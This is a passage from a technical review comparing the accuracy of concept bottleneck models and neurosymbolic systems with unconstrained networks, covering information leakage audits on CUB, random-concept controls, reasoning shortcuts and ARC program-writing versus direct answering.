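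Tapli and colleagues list published CUB accuracies of 81.0% for LaBo and 74.3% for Label-free CBM, two well-known systems of this kind. The systems come from separate papers with their own image encoders, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy the systems lose by using concepts. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) provide a matched baseline, a plain linear classifier trained on the same frozen CLIP encoder. It reached 71.7% on CUB, while LaBo reached 65.1%. Their own design, which arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts, reached 65.7%. It also trailed the linear classifier by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 (ten everyday categories), 4.5 on TinyImageNet (200 classes), and 10.4 on a dataset of human actions.

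Wang and Paschke then replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases. On TinyImageNet, a flat bottleneck built from these phrases reached 68.8%, only 1.1 points below LaBo. The meaning of the concepts mattered more on CUB, where random phrases gave 52.2%. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases were enough for 90% accuracy, and accuracy approached that of the linear classifier as the number of phrases approached 512, the number of features in the encoder's output. This happens because two successive weighted sums can act as one, as Tapli and colleagues found. A developer can therefore narrow the gap by lengthening the list of concepts without making the model depend more on what they mean.

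### Learning from an unconstrained teacher

A trained classifier's scores contain more information than the correct label alone. For a photograph of a husky, the classifier might also give "wolf" a fairly high score. Distillation uses these scores as extra training targets. Tapli and colleagues first train a linear classifier directly on the encoder's features, then train the bottleneck's final layer to match both the true labels and the linear classifier's scores.

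With a ResNet-50 encoder, an older standard network for images, distillation raised accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the teacher. Distillation closed about a third of the first gap and an eighth of the second. In this design, the concept layer is already in place when distillation begins, so the teacher can only improve how the final layer uses the concept scores and cannot restore information missing from them.

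The choice of models made a larger difference. Tapli and colleagues trained the concept layer to reproduce scores from a vision-language model, and on the 100-class task they tried four such models with each of four image encoders. With ResNet-50, the gap ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points, depending on the vision-language model. With Perception Encoder, the strongest encoder, the bottleneck reached 96.1% using the best vision-language model, compared with 96.6% for the linear classifier.

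The gap in points is smaller with the stronger encoder partly because the linear classifier makes fewer errors to begin with. The bottleneck made about 14% more errors than the linear classifier on ResNet-50, about 12% more on Perception Encoder, and about 7% more on the two encoders in between. In these results, then, the relative increase in errors didn't shrink steadily as encoders improved. Tapli and colleagues also warn that their distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

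### Taking the concepts from the network itself

A list of concepts written in advance may leave out features that a trained network relies on. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method that starts from those features. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features at a time, extracts candidate concepts from the trained model. A language model that can process images describes each concept in words and marks which photographs contain it. The method uses these labels to train a concept layer, inserts it into the original model, and limits each prediction to five concepts.

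This method was more accurate on bird species and skin lesions than the other bottlenecks tested, but the lead author acknowledged that uninterpretable models still do better.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing the gap. It also draws concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but uses an unconstrained teacher, a small two-layer network on the same frozen encoder, to guide the selection. In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck's and teacher's predictions differ most, looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the concept from those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a ten-class task, one round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

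The bottleneck matched its teacher on most of six image datasets, which did not include CUB. Its accuracy was within two points of the teacher's when classifying ten dog breeds and seven kinds of skin lesion, and higher than the teacher's when classifying 102 kinds of flower. The average gap was 0.4 points with about 145 concepts. Choosing concepts at random from the same pool gave a gap of 2.1 points with about 231 concepts, so the selection method improved accuracy while using fewer concepts. On two text-classification tasks, the bottlenecks came within 0.2 points of similar teachers.

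These gaps are among the smallest measured for a bottleneck, but the constraint is also looser. Stammer and colleagues name the concepts only after selecting them, so a wrong name has no effect on accuracy. Their results show that a short list of learned features can replace the encoder's full output, but not that a list people would have written down could do the same. The bottleneck also inherits its teacher's shortcuts, as Stammer and colleagues note, though these are easier to find among a few dozen concepts than among several thousand.

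### The effect of training time

Galliamov and colleagues tried to improve existing bottlenecks without changing their design. They added a penalty for information that the concept scores retain about the image, while still rewarding scores that predict the label. On CUB, the best of their penalised models reached 77.8%, up from 75.9%, but the end-to-end network reached 91.9%. On the other two datasets, the best bottleneck was 0.7 points behind the end-to-end network for animal species and 1.3 points ahead for everyday objects and animals.

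The 14.1-point gap on CUB probably overstates the effect of the structure. The bottlenecks in this comparison used several image networks and were trained for between 100 and 300 passes through the data. When Galliamov and colleagues trained a plain bottleneck for 1,000 passes instead of 100, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, more than four times the gain from their penalty. Adding the penalty to the longer training raised accuracy to 81.0%. Average concept accuracy barely changed with longer training, from 95.6% to 95.7%, so little of the improvement seems to have come from predicting the concepts more accurately.

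### Connecting the concepts by a causal graph

De Felice and colleagues come closest to measuring how much causal structure itself reduces performance. Their model replaces the usual direct link from every concept to the label with a learned causal graph and predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes. A separate network computes these weights from the image.

The causal bottleneck generally performed close to the end-to-end network. On a version of CUB with redefined concepts, it scored 58.1%, against 60.3% for the end-to-end network and 56.8% for a plain linear bottleneck. In detecting whether a celebrity's mouth was slightly open, it scored 74.7%, against 75.0% for the end-to-end network and 71.1% for the linear bottleneck. On chest X-rays showing possible collapsed lungs, it scored slightly higher than the end-to-end network, at 80.5% against 80.0%.

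Much of this accuracy may depend on the weights, which carry information from the image past the concepts. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a simulated lung-disease dataset, the plain bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while the causal one's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. They also prove that their design can approximate any function with any graph, and found similar accuracy with the true graph and the learned one. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. Because the weights carry image information, the data also appear to leave some of the model's answers to what-if questions undetermined, based on a theorem by Hwang and colleagues about models that use the raw image.

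The graph changes how the model responds to edits. One test used an invented hiring rule in which attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as qualified, which then affects whether the applicant should be hired. Setting "qualified" by hand should stop attractiveness from affecting the decision. In the causal model, its measured effect fell to zero. In the plain linear bottleneck, the effect was 21.9% after the edit, because attractiveness still had its own connection to the decision.

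### The gap by year

The table gives accuracy on CUB unless it names another dataset. A negative gap means that the bottleneck was ahead.

| Year | Study and setup | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Koh and colleagues, joint training | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| 2025 | De Felice and colleagues, redefined concepts, plain linear | 60.3% | 56.8% | 3.5 |
| 2025 | The same, causal graph | 60.3% | 58.1% | 2.2 |
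| 2026 | De Santis and colleagues, plain linear | 81.7% | 68.6% | 13.1 |
| 2026 | The same, concept embeddings | 81.7% | 81.8% | −0.1 |
| 2026 | Galliamov and colleagues, best main result | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.1 |
| 2026 | The same, plain bottleneck with penalty and 1,000 passes | 91.9% | 81.0% | 10.9 |
| 2026 | Wang and Paschke, frozen CLIP encoder | 71.7% | 65.7% | 6.0 |
| 2026 | Tapli and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 with distillation | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
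| 2026 | The same classes, Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| 2026 | Stammer and colleagues, average of six datasets | – | – | 0.4 |

The plain linear bottleneck did not improve over these years. Its larger gap in 2026 may partly reflect stricter training, since De Santis and colleagues gave the concept loss full weight, whereas Koh and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01. The gaps are smallest for designs that let more information through or draw their concepts from what the network already encodes.

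The baselines also changed. Wang and Paschke, Tapli and colleagues, and Stammer and colleagues compare the bottleneck with a small classifier on a frozen encoder. This isolates the effect of adding a concept layer to a finished encoder, but a network trained end to end on the task might beat both. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of applying the constraint from the start of training, when it could affect which features the encoder learns, because the encoder has already learned most of what the task requires without any constraint.

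Every task in the table has a fixed list of at most a few hundred labels, and the test images resemble the training images. Birds photographed against changed backgrounds are a separate test. The accuracy gap may well be wider on larger tasks. Tapli and colleagues' distilled bottleneck was 5.8 points behind on 100 ImageNet classes and 11.9 points behind on 365 kinds of scene, although the two tasks differ in more than size. In open-ended work such as writing a report or a program, there is no fixed set of answers to derive a concept list from, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A classifier's accuracy gap also can't be converted into an estimate of how much a concept layer would reduce a language model's performance.

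## Audits of how much accuracy really passes through the concepts

The concept embedding model (CEM) that De Santis and colleagues tested on CUB was as accurate as an end-to-end network, but this doesn't show that its accuracy came from the concepts. If a model predicts the species using information other than its displayed concept scores, the accuracy gap between it and an end-to-end network can be zero while a person reading the scores learns nothing about the prediction. The gap measures the accuracy lost to explicit structure only to the extent that the prediction depends on that structure.

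Information can bypass the concepts through a side channel or leak through the concept scores, and a test for leakage can miss a side channel. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than their true values do. The difference was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for CEM, and 0.002 for ECBM, an energy-based model. ECBM seems to have almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label.

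### Early experiments on leakage

Concept scores can help a prediction even when the concepts are irrelevant to it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left all 4s and 5s out of the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values could support only 50% accuracy. The bottleneck reached 69%. The network had learned the concepts without seeing the odd-or-even labels, so joint training did not cause the gain. Its concept probabilities still varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the final step used that variation.

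Leakage can also make up for a concept that is missing from the list. In another of their experiments, the label was whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and each number was equally likely to be positive or negative. The model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Half the time those two have the same sign, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, and a prediction based only on the two concepts is a guess. The two concepts therefore support at most 75% accuracy, but a jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%.

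Rounding each concept score to yes or no removes small variations in the score, but rounded concepts can still carry more information than their designers intended. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a model distinguished odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy using soft scores and 78.3% using yes-or-no values.

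*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reported a similar problem on CUB. With a weight of 0.01 on the concept loss, as Koh and colleagues used, a joint model identified the species correctly in 82.1% of images but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. Raising the weight to 1 increased that share to 47.7% but lowered species accuracy to 75.4%. Correcting concepts by hand made the jointly trained models less accurate, because each correction erased information that the final step had learned to use.

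Havasi and colleagues also trained models whose final step received only yes-or-no values. The basic version reached 79.5% accuracy. A version that predicted each concept partly from the ones before it reached 81.7% and got every concept right for 81.4% of images. But all CUB photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so even with yes-or-no values, a network can get all 112 right by recognising the species from any cue and producing that species' list. The second version lost almost no accuracy, but it may not have avoided leakage.

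The effect of rounding also depends on the training method. In the CUB results of Galliamov and colleagues, rounding lowered the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 65.0%. With independent training, accuracy was 63.9% for the soft version and 64.4% for the rounded one. The final step isn't given the network's scores during independent training, so it can't learn to use their small variations.

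### How much the CUB concepts can explain

Saralajew and colleagues audited where the accuracy on CUB comes from. They first compared the concept labels that one annotator recorded for each photograph with the class-level labels that Koh and colleagues derived from them. The two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only about 84% of those where the annotator was most certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. This can happen when, for example, only one sex has the attribute.

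A network that judged each photograph by what it shows would therefore match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, compared with about 95% for CEM and an ordinary bottleneck. Annotators' mistakes may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the models predicting what is typical of the species, including features that the photograph doesn't show. High concept accuracy on CUB thus partly reflects recognition of species rather than attributes.

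To estimate how well the concepts alone identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image concept labels, without the photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing and more than 70% reported for widely used bottlenecks. Concepts could support accuracy above 37.5%, because the labels record only one person's yes-or-no judgments, whereas a network can detect how curved a beak is.

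The choice of labels also explains why researchers disagree about whether CUB's concepts are complete. Havasi and colleagues treat the concepts as complete, which is reasonable for class-level labels because a full set of them identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues' view that the concepts are incomplete is reasonable for per-image labels.

### Testing for a side channel

Saralajew and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum, to predict the species from a finished model's concept scores. If the probe is much less accurate than the model itself, the model is probably using information that isn't in the scores.

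| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

For CEM, the probe falls 7.2 points short with class-level labels and 15.3 points short with per-image labels. A probe on CEM's internal vectors does much better, reaching 75.0% and 68.6% respectively. Probing can therefore recover nearly all of the model's accuracy when the information is available, and the missing information appears to be in the vectors.

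The ordinary bottleneck has no second route by design, yet its probe also falls short of the model's accuracy, by 3.6 and 1.0 points. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this shortfall may occur because the model's final step was trained jointly with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores. If this also affects CEM, its side channel may account for only about half of the 7.2-point shortfall but most of the 15.3-point one.

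With class-level labels, probes on the two models' scores reach nearly equal accuracy, 69.7% and 69.0%, so CEM's higher accuracy comes almost entirely from outside its scores. Rounding the scores makes little difference with these labels, as expected if the scores mostly encode one list of concepts per species. With per-image labels, rounding lowers the probe's accuracy on CEM's scores to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% reference, but leaves it at 52.1% for the ordinary bottleneck.

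### How species information enters the scores

Concept scores can contain species information even when there is no side channel. To study this, Saralajew and colleagues built models that predict species only through a linear probe on the scores. They varied how much of the image each score could depend on. In a ResNet-50, a score can depend on most or all of a 224-pixel-wide image. A BagNet processes the image in small square patches, and the score for a concept is the highest value from any patch.

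| Area each score can use | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patch | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33-pixel patch | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. The first four rows support this but don't prove it, because smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise. Concept accuracy falls by 5.4 points from the first row to the second, which means about six more wrong concepts per bird. Such errors could explain some of the lost species accuracy.

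Joint training gives clearer evidence. With the 33-pixel patch, adding the species labels to training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The scores became more useful for predicting the species even though they described the named concepts less accurately.

The size of the scores can also carry information about the species. In an ordinary bottleneck, the score for a concept depends on how closely the image's feature vector aligns with the concept's vector and on the lengths of both vectors. A long feature vector can activate many concepts at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths in a separate experiment, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

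Their most constrained model, with the 33-pixel patch and concept-only training, reached 43% with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels. They note that these results are close to the 37.5% reference. This may be partly a coincidence, because the reference uses per-image labels and the model with those labels is more than 12 points below it.

### Whether the scores respond to the bird

A patch-based model shows which part of the photograph produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch was close to the body part the concept describes. With class-level labels, it was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of a wing or tail, which works because the head is distinctive and every photograph of a species has the same labels. Per-image labels narrowed the gap, to 59% for head concepts and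 46% for body concepts.

They also blurred the relevant body part and measured how much the concept score fell. CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person looking at the scores would have seen little sign of why. The constrained model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.437, compared with 0.082 for a random area. The falls are not directly comparable between the two models because they use different image networks, cropping and score scales.

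The audit covers only one dataset, whose per-image labels are noisy. Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of design choices, and replacing a ResNet with a BagNet changes more than the patch size. They therefore present the results as evidence about how species information enters the scores, not as an exact breakdown of a model's accuracy. They did not test how well the models respond when people correct the concepts.

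### Random concepts and the number of effective concepts

Another way to audit a bottleneck is to replace its concepts with meaningless ones and measure how much accuracy it loses. Tapli and colleagues found that random strings worked well when the concept scores and the label scores were both weighted sums. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already proved a limit on the error from using random concepts, which shrinks as more concepts are added. Suppose an image encoder produces d features and a concept layer turns them into k scores using random weights. A weighted sum of those scores can then approximate any linear classifier on the original features with an expected squared error of at most a constant times 1 − k/d, which falls to zero when k reaches d.

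The VLG-CBM paper proposes limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight in the rule for each class. A limit of five prevents the final step from combining hundreds of scores and keeps each explanation short enough to read. VLG-CBM itself uses a language model to propose concepts and an object detector to find them in the training images. With a CLIP encoder and a limit of five, it reached 60.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 25.4% for random concepts.

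The limit was much less effective with a ResNet-18 encoder. Random concepts reached 68.9%, only 6.9 points below VLG-CBM and well above the 53.5% of Label-free CBM, an established system with meaningful concepts. This may be because the ResNet-18 features already separated the species well. Training can also choose among many random concepts, since there are almost 300 billion ways to pick five from a list of 512. A low number of effective concepts is therefore not enough to show that their meaning matters, and a random control with the same encoder is still necessary.

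For each training image, VLG-CBM's object detector looks only for concepts that the language model proposed for that image's class, so the concept labels reveal something about the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that this causes leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on CelebA, compared with 41% for an ordinary bottleneck.

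Srivastava and colleagues also tested explanations that list only the five most important concepts. They took three earlier systems with no limit on effective concepts and kept only the five largest weights for each species. This changed between 49% and 98% of the predictions, so a list of the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined the answer. In VLG-CBM with a limit of five, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

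### The case for keeping some leakage

Removing all leakage can make a model too inaccurate to use when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore argues that designers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. The paper counts side channels as leakage and defines leakage as benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency requires the extra information to supply what the concepts lack about the label. Localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the model that changes when a user edits that concept. This rules out a model that stores the whole answer elsewhere, because its concepts would add nothing to the prediction.

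Espinosa Zarlenga tested a model that combined concept scores with 500 unnamed neurons on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. Training penalised the model for label errors made when the concepts were set to their true values. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra neurons, and predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did. Correcting its concepts by hand also improved its predictions. A similar model trained without the penalty barely responded to corrections, so leakage can be harmful if training doesn't control it.

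This is good evidence that a model with extra information can remain correctable, but weaker evidence that people can understand its predictions from its concepts. The 500 neurons are a side channel, and the model with them is 25.7 points more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that, on average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models. But hundreds of smaller weights can still determine a prediction together, as they did in the systems that Srivastava and colleagues pruned. Replacing the side channel's content and counting how many predictions stay the same, as in Debot and Marra's test, would measure this dependence directly.

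*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the richer concept representations in designs like CEM tend to amplify leakage and may make these models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but argue that researchers need to find its source before crediting the concepts with the accuracy. Their blurring test supports this caution because CEM's extra information makes it more accurate, but a person who reads the scores can miss the evidence that changed its prediction.

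### Correcting a reported gap

A fairer accuracy gap is the end-to-end network's accuracy minus that of a probe on the concept scores. It equals the reported gap plus the structured model's accuracy minus the probe's.

De Santis and colleagues reported a gap of −0.1 points for CEM on CUB, meaning CEM was slightly ahead. The audit's probe on CEM fell 7.2 points short with class-level labels, so the corrected gap is about 7.1 points. If the probe underestimates CEM as much as it seems to underestimate the ordinary bottleneck, the gap is about 3.5 points. Both figures are rough because they combine results from models that two teams trained separately.

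This correction removes the side channel but not the leakage within the scores. In the per-image results, the probe on CEM's scores reached 52.2%, 14.7 points above the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support. Some of that difference may come from real visual detail that a yes-or-no label can't record, so 14.7 points is better treated as a rough upper estimate of the leakage than as an amount to add to the gap.

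## Neurosymbolic systems compared with end-to-end networks

The final step of a concept bottleneck model is trained on data, so it can learn to use information that leaks into the concept scores. In most neurosymbolic systems, the final step is a program written by people, and training changes only the network that supplies the symbols. An addition program, for example, has no parameters that training could adjust to exploit slight variations in a score. But the network can still supply wrong symbols that happen to give the right answer.

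### Learning digits from their sums

The digit-addition system described earlier gives each sum the total probability of all the digit pairs that produce it. Its network can learn to read digits from training pairs labelled only with their sum.

A training example might be an image of a 1 and an image of a 2, labelled with their sum, 3. Early in training, the network might give the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 7. For the second image, those probabilities might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The pairs that add up to 3 are (1,2), with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and (2,1), with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The system therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.48, and the loss is −ln 0.48, or about 0.73.

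The training signal depends on how much each pair contributes to the 0.48. The pair (1,2) contributes 87.5% and (2,1) contributes 12.5%. With a standard output layer, the correction to each digit's score is proportional to the difference between the digit's share and its current probability. For the first image, training pushes the probability of a 1 from 0.6 towards 0.875, of a 2 from 0.3 towards 0.125, and of a 7 towards zero, since no digit added to 7 makes 3. The network gets a target for each digit even though the digits are not labelled. Sums of 0 and 18 are especially useful because only one pair produces each.

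The rules don't have to be arithmetic. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) uses a logic engine that works backwards from the label and lists every combination of symbols that would produce it. The loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability, so training works even if the rules have no derivative. The lists can become long, from at most 10 combinations for a sum of two digits to as many as 6,000 for a sum of five.

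Errors also compound as the number of symbols grows, as they did for logical rules built on bird concepts. If the network gets 99% of digits right and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four digits right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). That falls to 82% for 20 digits and 37% for 100. A wrong digit usually makes the sum wrong, although two mistakes occasionally cancel out.

In principle, this structure does not reduce accuracy, because the digits determine the sum. An end-to-end network would have to learn both to recognise the digits and to add them.

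### When the system must also find the rules

Thoma and colleagues tested a harder version in which the system starts with no rules. Each input is a row of eight handwritten digits, where a 1 means "true" and a 2 means "false". A hidden list of rules determines the label. For example, the label might be "yes" if the first three values are false, unless the fourth is true.

The system evolves a list of rules. In each generation, it creates variants of the current list, some with a new random rule and some with a shortened version of the latest rule. It trains a network for each variant and selects one, favouring those that improve on the previous list. Its median accuracy across 150 runs approached 99%. The end-to-end baseline used the same image network with extra layers that output the label directly. Its median accuracy was above 98%, though training occasionally failed, leaving much lower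 accuracy.

The typical accuracy gap was therefore about zero, but the structured system needed far more computation. Each generation trains at least 12 networks for five passes through the data. One run took 74 generations, or at least 4,440 passes, compared with 100 for the baseline. Much of this computation goes into searching for rules, which a system with rules written by people would not need to do.

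The task also suits both methods unusually well. The labels come from exactly the kind of rules that the neurosymbolic system searches for. Eight yes-or-no statements have only 256 combinations, so the 20,000 training examples repeat each one dozens of times, and the end-to-end network could memorize the answer for each.

### Replacing the trained network with a prompted model

A network trained through one program usually works only for that program's task. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can often name the symbols from written instructions and a few examples. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with systems trained using Scallop and ISED, two frameworks for training networks through programs.

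The comparison used five tasks. In Sum5, the system adds five handwritten digits, and in HWF5 it evaluates a handwritten expression with three digits and two operators. In CLUTRR, it works out how two people in a written story are related. In CLEVR, it answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. In Leaf, it identifies a plant's species from a photograph, and the program works out the species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture. The last three columns of the table are for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of prompted models.

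| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 97.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% |
| HWF5 | 96.6% | 71.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| CLUTRR | 40.0% | 79.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

The Qwen models improved with size on every task, and the best prompted models overtook the trained systems on CLUTRR and CLEVR but remained behind on Sum5, HWF5 and Leaf. Errors compound across the five digits in Sum5, so a small difference in per-digit accuracy produces a larger difference in the score. If mistakes are independent, 97.5% on five digits corresponds to about 99.5% per digit, and 86.0% to about 97.0%. HWF5 seems to involve a different problem. The largest InternVL model scored 83% on Sum5 but 0% on HWF5, which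 suggests that it consistently misread something, perhaps an operator. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have closed these gaps.

Some of the trained systems' lead also came from fitting peculiarities of the data. In one Sum5 example, a digit labelled "2" looks more like a 1. Scallop's network classified it as a 2, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified it as a 1. Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered the trained system's accuracy by 21 points on HWF5 and 11 on Leaf, and the prompted model's by 6 points on each.

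All the systems in the table pass their symbols to a program, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy the program itself gains or loses. Stein and colleagues came closer to measuring this by running Gemini 2.0 Flash on CLUTRR and CLEVR with a program and without one, where the model reasoned in words before answering. Accuracy with the program stayed high as the questions required more steps, while the model that reasoned in words fell behind, so the accuracy gap was negative and widened in the program's favour on harder questions. But people had specified the program in advance, while the model reasoning in words had to work out the steps as well as recognise the objects.

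That advantage may disappear if a language model has to write the program. Stein and colleagues show ChatGPT writing incorrect code for a CLEVR question, and they warn that such tools could do worse on these questions than prompting alone. This single example from early 2025 doesn't establish how often current models fail this way. Their only evidence on photographs comes from Leaf, where they did not test an ordinary end-to-end classifier, so the accuracy gap can't be measured there. The Leaf results do show how a system can reach high accuracy with symbols that people wouldn't accept.

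### Right answers from wrong symbols

Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a network learns symbols with the wrong meanings but the program still produces the right answers. This can happen even in digit addition. Suppose every training pair contains one even digit and one odd digit. If the network reads every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower, the errors cancel and every training sum is correct. But given a 2 and a 4, the network reads 3 and 5, and the program answers 8 instead of 6.

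Pairs of even digits in the training data would have exposed this mistake. Labelling some individual digits would also expose it, as would using the same digits in a different program, such as one that multiplies them. Measuring test accuracy on more pairs of one even and one odd digit would not expose it.

On Leaf, the program's rules came from a plant database, and some of the features they need are very hard to see in a photograph. For one leaf, the program reached the right species from the finely serrated margin and smooth texture that Scallop's network predicted, but not from the smooth margin and glossy texture that Gemini predicted. Scallop's network may have recognised the species and output the features that the program required, much as bottlenecks on CUB predict attributes that the photograph doesn't show.

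Stein and colleagues asked ten people to judge 45 such disagreements, all from photographs that Scallop classified correctly and Gemini did not. On average, people rejected Scallop's symbol in 59% of questions about margins, 60% about shape and 47% about texture. They often disagreed with one another, especially about texture, so many of these features may not be visible.

Stein and colleagues estimate that, in the cases where Scallop beat Gemini, it had the right symbols only 16% of the time on Leaf, 14% on CLEVR and never on CLUTRR. On CLEVR, some of the errors were harmless because they concerned objects the question wasn't about. On CLUTRR, Scallop's network sometimes predicted a made-up family relationship that let an incomplete program reach the right answer.

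These figures allow a rough correction of Scallop's accuracy on Leaf. Scallop scored 81.1% and Gemini 40.5%, so Scallop was right and Gemini wrong on at least 40.6% of the photographs. If Scallop's symbols were wrong in 84% of those cases, it named the right species from wrong symbols on at least 34% of all photographs, which leaves at most 47% where both the species and the symbols were right. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a small human study, but the correction would remove most of Scallop's lead over Gemini.

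Like leakage, shortcuts make the reported accuracy gap understate the accuracy lost by requiring correct symbols. When the program is incomplete, however, the system really does lose accuracy because the answer has to pass through that program. In one CLUTRR example, the prompted model extracted the relationships correctly, but the program couldn't derive the answer from them.

Shortcuts can also slow training. In some runs by Thoma and colleagues, the network classified every image as the same digit. A rule, such as one requiring several statements to be true, then applied to every input. The system therefore gave every input the same label, and it scored well because many inputs had that label. One run stayed in this state from generation 3 to generation 21 before leaving it and passing 99%.

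### Writing a program or answering directly

Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, allow a closer comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to solve these puzzles. One version writes many candidate Python functions to transform the grid, discards those that fail to reproduce the examples, and runs the rest on the new grid. The other outputs the answer directly. A language model created the training data by varying and recombining 100 human-written Python solutions, later increased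 to 160. In the main experiments, both versions learned from the same puzzles.

The table gives the share of 400 public validation puzzles that each method solved within two tries. Test-time training means training the model further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

| Setup | Writing a program | Answering directly | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
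| 100,000 puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| 200,000 puzzles, no test-time training | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% |
| The same, with test-time training for direct answers | 30.50% | 29.75% | 43.25% |
| Largest dataset, all improvements | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |
| Scaled-down system | 14.00% | 32.25% | 36.50% |

The accuracy gap ranges from 11 points in favour of programs to 18 points against them, even though the underlying model is the same throughout. Better training data helped program writing more than direct answering. Test-time training then removed almost all of the programs' lead. The comparison in the fifth row is less even than the others, because the largest dataset included 100,000 extra examples for direct answering only.

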